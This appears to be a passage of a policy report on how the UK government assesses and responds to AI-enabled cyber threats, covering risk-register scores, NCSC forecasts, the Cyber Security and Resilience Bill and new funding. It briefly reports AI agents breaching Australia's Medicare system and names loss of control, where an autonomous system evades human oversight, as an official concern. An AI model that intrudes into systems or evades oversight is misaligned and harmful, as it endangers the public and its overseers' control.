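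According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the water scenario has a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent (a score of 4) and a "moderate" impact (a score of 3). The government assesses attacks over two years, so the likelihood is the chance of at least one such attack in that period. Risk 11 and the new scenarios for data centres and police systems have the same scores, so the figures printed for water may be the average for the group.

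An NCSC judgement would mainly affect the likelihood score, which depends on attackers' capability and intent and on the vulnerability of their targets. The forecast that attackers will use AI against known flaws in old industrial equipment by 2028 concerns capability. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) addresses vulnerability when it blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. On intent, the NCSC judges that China highly likely has the intent to use AI against British infrastructure. The impact score would change only if the owner rewrote the scenario, for instance so that a single attacker disabled several water companies at once.

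Even a correct forecast might not change the published score. The likelihood could double from 10 to 20 per cent and stay within the 5 to 25 per cent band. Anything above 25 per cent scores 5, the maximum, and that band covers every term on the probability yardstick from "unlikely" to "almost certain".

The NCSC's most confident judgements, such as "almost certain" growth in attacks, also describe trends across thousands of attempts, most of which fail or do limited damage, whereas the register gives the chance of one severe event. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) gives the NCSC's count of just over 200 infrastructure incidents in the year to May 2026. At that pace, there would be about 400 over the register's two-year horizon. If we assume for simplicity that each has the same independent chance of becoming a severe attack, a chance of between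 1 in 7,800 and 1 in 1,400 per incident would produce an overall likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent.

On the same assumptions, twice as many incidents would raise a 10 per cent likelihood to 19 per cent. But the number of attacks is a poor guide to the score. If all the additional incidents were phishing attempts by novices who could not operate a treatment works, the likelihood of the severe scenario would hardly change. It could rise considerably without any increase in incidents if a handful of skilled attackers had much better tools.

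This also explains why two official figures can differ widely without conflicting. The NCSC's forecast of an AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 implies a probability of 80 to 90 per cent, while the register gives severe cyber attacks on infrastructure a probability of 5 to 25 per cent over a similar period. Ransomware that locked one operator's office computers for a day would fulfil the NCSC's forecast, but it would be far less severe than an attack that made a water company lose control of its plant.

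### How far the forecasts have changed the register

Darren Jones, Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, said when he presented the 2026 edition that "AI offers new ways for criminals to carry out cyber-attacks against us". Infosecurity Magazine reported that he gave the spread of AI as one of the reasons for the update. The National Police Chiefs' Council named "AI enhanced attack methodologies" among the developments that had increased the cyber risk to policing, but this was in a general answer about cyber risks, and it did not give them as the reason for the new police scenario.

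The government explains individual additions by referring to past incidents. The guide attributes the water scenario to lessons from reported attacks on the sector, and another new risk, "digital resilience failure", to the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. That outage began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike and involved no attacker.

AI has had no visible effect on the main cyber risk score. Risk 11 scored 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact in January 2025, and had the same scores in July 2026, after the NCSC's May 2025 forecast. The forecast may have raised the estimated likelihood without moving it into a higher band, better defences may have offset the predicted increase in threat, or departments may not have acted on the forecast. The published averages are too coarse to distinguish between these explanations.

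The NCSC's work probably reaches the people who score the risks. The intelligence agencies are among the experts whom risk owners can consult, and the guide's sentence on faster attacks and lower barriers closely resembles the NCSC's judgements. However, the sentence has no citation, and others also held that view by 2026. Risk owners who wanted evidence of harm as well as capability also had some reason to wait. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were fixing far more flaws than before but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

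The register predates the NCSC's forecasts to 2028 and its warning about the newest models. Officials update the classified assessment on a rolling basis, so they may have raised the scores since July. The public analysis of chronic risks dates from July 2025, so it is among the analyses that the NCSC now considers likely to be out of date.

### Criticism and the government's reply

Auditors and MPs have concentrated on the condition of the government's own systems, which counts as vulnerability in the risk calculation. A witness, in evidence published by UK Parliament, cited 2025 reports on government cyber resilience by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, and the Public Accounts Committee of MPs. The witness said that ransomware attacks on councils had since shown the risks in practice, when social care staff could not reach information they needed to protect vulnerable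 people. POST reports that 28 per cent of the public sector's IT was "risky legacy" technology in 2024. The government has replied that it plans to depend less on such systems and has set priority actions for 2026.

The police chiefs criticised how responsibility for risks is divided, telling the parliamentary inquiry that private companies did not appear to face the same expectations as the police and did not own the risks that ended in police intervention. They asked for firms in sectors such as energy, transport and telecommunications to be legally required to keep resilience plans up to date.

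The method has also drawn criticism, mainly because of Covid-19. Before the pandemic, planners had based their worst-case scenario on influenza. In the 2025 register, the government accepted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been, and said it was moving towards using several varied scenarios where one would be too narrow. It has since brought in outside experts and promised independent panels to examine preparations for the largest crises. The scoring method is under review, and the Cabinet Office plans to apply the lessons from 2027.

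That review matters for AI because the older method noted links between risks but scored only single events, not several emergencies at once. The NCSC expects AI to increase the scale at which attackers work, and simultaneous attacks on many organisations are a plausible result. The Cabinet Office says the review will "consider multiple risk-scenarios", which could mean simultaneous emergencies or just more than one version of each risk.

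## What the government has done in response

Ministers can order departments to secure their computers, but they need legal powers to compel private companies to do the same. Most of what they have asked of business since the NCSC's forecasts began is voluntary, and a bill that would put firmer duties on essential services is still in Parliament. By early December 2026, the government had not published the successor to the 2022 strategy, which should have tied these measures together.

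### A code for AI developers

The government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles cover the life of an AI system from design to disposal, and apply to the companies that develop AI systems, the organisations that run them and those that control the data. Developers who follow the code assess threats before building a system, keep track of their models and data, check suppliers, test before release, issue security updates and monitor how the system behaves in use. The code is voluntary, although it words some provisions as requirements and others as recommendations.

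ETSI, the European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary too, unless a law or a contract refers to it. A hospital buying an AI product, for example, can cite the standard in the contract instead of writing its own security terms. Influencing AI standards was a goal of the 2022 strategy, and this is probably its clearest success on AI.

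The code addresses one danger the NCSC described in May 2025, that attackers would get into organisations through the AI systems connected to their data. It offers little protection against a criminal who uses a well-secured model to attack someone else's old server.

### The public sector's own systems

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan*, published in January 2026, conceded that the public sector could not meet the strategy's target of resilience to known vulnerabilities by 2030. In its first year, GovAssure, a scheme for checking departments' defences, had found widespread weakness in basic tasks such as monitoring networks, planning for incidents and keeping the equipment lists that departments need to patch vulnerabilities quickly.

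The government is strengthening central control through a new Government Cyber Unit, with over £210 million of central investment. The unit sets direction, supports departments and measures their progress. Each department is accountable for its own security and usually for that of the bodies it oversees, so the Department of Health and Social Care is accountable for the whole health sector. The government plans to build the central functions by March 2027, scale them up until 2029, and improve them after that.

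The plan is government policy, not a statute, but departments still face mandatory requirements. Ministers intend these to be equivalent to the requirements that the law will place on essential services. For public services that the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments run, the plan is only a recommendation.

None of the plan's four objectives is specific to AI. Two of them, better visibility of risk and quicker responses to fast-moving events, would help against faster attacks whatever their cause. Old technology is a harder problem because modern security tools often cannot defend it. In the foreword, Ian Murray, then the minister responsible, wrote that departments "must urgently invest in replacing legacy systems". Departments therefore pay much of the cost from their own budgets, where it competes with spending on front-line services.

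In July 2026, Andy Burnham became prime minister and disbanded the plan's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that peers put an urgent question about the decision. The plan's main remedy was clear accountability, and it had made the department's most senior official the owner of cyber risk across government. Within about six months of the plan, that post needed a replacement.

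### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, which require operators in sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water to protect their systems. MLex's *UK businesses to face new cybersecurity duties, increased oversight in bill* (2025) describes the version ministers introduced in November 2025. That version extended the regulations to data centres, let regulators designate "critical suppliers", tied fines to a company's turnover and allowed ministers to direct regulators during national security threats.

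The Bill would also tighten reporting by requiring organisations to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The NCSC would receive the notices alongside the regulators. Organisations would have to report significant breaches of a system's security even when the service kept running, which matters because a skilled intruder may spend months inside a network before doing any damage. These reports should give the NCSC better evidence for its forecasts, since its incident counts now depend partly on who chooses to ask for help.

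Data centre operators, digital service providers and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) would also have to warn affected customers. Customers may find these warnings hard to trust, because a real notice telling them to change their passwords looks much like a phishing email. Exclaimer, which sells email products, found that 46 per cent of 1,000 British adults had doubted whether a message they received was genuine.

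The government tabled an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October 2026, eleven months after the Bill entered Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how such incidents happen and prevent a repeat, and that secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry.

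Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She wrote that it would let the state inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. In her reading, the law could cover a model's developer as a critical supplier if an energy company used the model. She objected that Parliament had almost no time to scrutinise such a power, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and cannot risk losing them.

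The two accounts are compatible, because one gives the clause's purpose and the other its possible reach. This strengthens Smith's concern about scrutiny. If the detail comes in secondary legislation, which MPs and peers cannot normally amend, the debate on the Bill was their main chance to set limits. Her evidence on access is weaker. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Those delays predate the clause, so they show that developers sometimes hold models back from the UK, but not that the clause would make them do so more often. A delay would still hurt defenders, who want the newest models so they can find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

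Ministers made other changes in the autumn. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes amendments that would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports a broader test for which incidents must be reported, and that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

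The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reported that enforcement was not expected until 2028, although officials had completed the core provisions in 2022.

Peers on the National Resilience Committee think the Bill is too weak as well as too slow. In their November report, summarised in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026), they called for regulation with a wider scope and for regulators with enough staff and money to enforce it. The second request may matter more, because widening a regulator's scope will achieve little if it cannot inspect the companies it already covers.

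### Persuading everyone else

Most companies fall outside the Bill, and ministers have relied on persuasion to reach them. They wrote to business leaders about AI and cyber threats in April 2026, in a letter that carried no legal force. In July they launched the Cyber Resilience Pledge at 10 Downing Street. More than 140 businesses had signed by September, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). Signatories make three commitments:

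- The board takes responsibility for cyber security.
- The company joins Early Warning, a free NCSC service that alerts organisations to possible attacks on their networks.
- The company requires its suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate of basic security.

None of these mentions AI. The supply-chain commitment has the most force because, although companies sign it voluntarily, it is close to compulsory for small suppliers that want their business. Cyber Essentials has plenty of room to grow. Organisations obtained a record 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, but Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees, so even if each certificate had gone to a different one, only about 4 per cent would be covered.

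Cyber Essentials also gives organisations 14 days to install updates for the most serious flaws, whereas the NCSC now recommends installing them within hours on internet-facing systems. A supplier could therefore meet the pledge and still be exposed for nearly two weeks.

### The long wait for a new strategy

The government first planned to publish a new national cyber strategy by the end of 2025, when the 2022 strategy's outcomes were due. It missed that date, renamed the document the National Cyber Action Plan and had it nearly ready in July 2026. Keir Starmer then resigned as prime minister, and officials postponed the launch. They planned to publish in mid-November instead but missed that date too. Martin's sources said in late November that the new target was 9 December, and a government spokesperson would not discuss the timing.

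Baroness Northover, a Liberal Democrat member of the resilience committee, called the absence of a plan "not just frustrating" but "serious". Officials told Martin that the delays hid substantial work. These views are compatible, because the Bill and the pledge went ahead without the plan. But for almost a year the country has had no published set of current outcomes against which to judge that work.

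Only the plan's outline is known. Martin understood that it would have three pillars, Threat, Growth and Resilience, and reported that the government describes the pledge as central to it. The government has said that the plan will set out an approach to cyber security "for the age of AI" and include a call to action for every organisation. People familiar with the document said the important part would be its schedule, which should give dates for particular actions. Most of the AI items in the 2022 strategy had no dates.

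The best public guide to the thinking behind it is a lecture Richard Horne gave in June 2026 at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. Horne divided cyberspace into three areas. The "near space" is the defence of individual organisations, and the "far space" is offensive action against adversaries. The "mid space" between them is shared cloud, technology and telecommunications infrastructure, most of which private companies own. He said the government would work with those companies to strengthen this infrastructure and disrupt attackers who use it.

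The NCSC forecasts that many organisations will fall behind attackers who use AI, and the idea of a mid space addresses this problem. Training every small firm to patch within hours is unrealistic, but a cloud provider that fixes a flaw in its own service protects thousands of customers at once, without their having to do anything. The government does not own this infrastructure, so it has to persuade, pay or regulate the providers. Horne used the word "partner" to describe this relationship.

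### The AI minister's pledges and the money behind them

In a speech on 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called a major cyber attack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable". Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, reported that he meant an attack like the recent breach in Australia, where OpenAI's agents got into the Medicare health system.

Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the details the same day in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Two pilots had used frontier AI (the most capable models available) to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (stores of a program's source code) belonging to 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. He did not say how serious the flaws were or how long the repairs took. Without those figures, it is unclear whether AI is helping departments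 fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

His other pledges concern AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The government is planning how to respond when an agent causes serious harm, and is considering how organisations might report near misses. The Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies for which governments usually prepare. It also named loss of control, in which an autonomous system evades human oversight, as a risk to consider under the Bill. The July risk register had no scenario for loss of control. These pledges are commitments to prepare plans, and none yet requires AI developers to do anything.

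Narayan also confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had worked with the developers and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. The wording suggests that access depends on the goodwill of companies and a foreign government, which may help explain why ministers wanted a power in the Bill.

The October budget put money behind part of this programme, according to Martin:

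| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million over four years | The institute's work on advanced AI |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Threats from AI agents acting autonomously |
| NCSC | £70 million | A centre that uses AI to hunt for vulnerabilities |
| Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | AI agents that find and fix weaknesses in government and infrastructure networks |

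### How far the state should intervene

RUSI researchers have argued that the government should intervene more and rely less on advice and voluntary action. The economic argument is similar to the one for regulating pollution. A company that spends less on security keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the harm from an attack. When criminals attacked Synnovis, which tests blood for London hospitals, the hospitals cancelled operations for patients who had no say in the firm's security budget. Buyers also can't easily tell secure software from insecure software, so careful suppliers struggle to charge more. The result is the "tech on the cheap" that the NCSC has complained about.

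The government has accepted some of this. Narayan told Parliament that every business has a responsibility to stay secure and that "Government cannot do this alone", which is an argument for persuasion, but he also promised in his speech to legislate wherever necessary. In the budget, the government committed to consulting in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Making software companies liable for insecure products would put the cost on the firms best able to prevent the flaws, and would affect far more than the sectors in the Bill. Critics would probably object that prices would rise, and that liability could deter volunteers who maintain free software unless the law exempted them.

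Government intervention can be slow, as ransomware policy shows. The government planned to consult in mid-2024 on requiring all victims to report attacks, licensing ransom payments and banning payments by operators of critical infrastructure, but the general election stopped the consultation. Martin expects ministers to put the proposals into a National Security Bill in 2027, together with reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, the main law against hacking. Some fear that those reforms would not protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

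### Whether the measures fit the problem

The NCSC's central forecast is that AI will help attackers exploit known flaws in old systems faster than the owners can repair them. The new spending is strongest on finding flaws, which is useful for code that a department wrote and can still change, as in Narayan's pilots. It is less useful for a system whose supplier has closed or stopped issuing updates, because finding defects does not repair them. Only Cyber Shield is meant to fix weaknesses as well as find them, and letting an AI agent alter a live network brings back the danger of outages from hasty patches.

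Replacing old systems would solve the problem more completely, but the government has not announced a large enough programme to do this. The £210 million for the Government Cyber Unit pays for direction and support. For comparison, the department's plan estimates that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage cost the UK economy between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion.

The government's timetable also fits the threat poorly. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best hacking ability during 2027. It also expects attacks on old infrastructure technology by 2028. Enforcement of the Bill is not due to begin until 2028, when the Government Cyber Action Plan will still be in its second phase. Some operators will act before the law requires it, but those with the oldest equipment and the least money are the most likely to wait.

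The Bill is the measure with the most potential for water companies. It would require "appropriate and proportionate" security, a standard that regulators could tighten as attacks get faster without returning to Parliament. An operator could argue that rushing a patch onto the computers that run a treatment works is disproportionate, and might well be right. The regulator would then have to require a different measure, such as disconnecting those computers from the internet or keeping staff who can run the plant by hand, and would need inspectors who understand the plant well enough to choose the right one.
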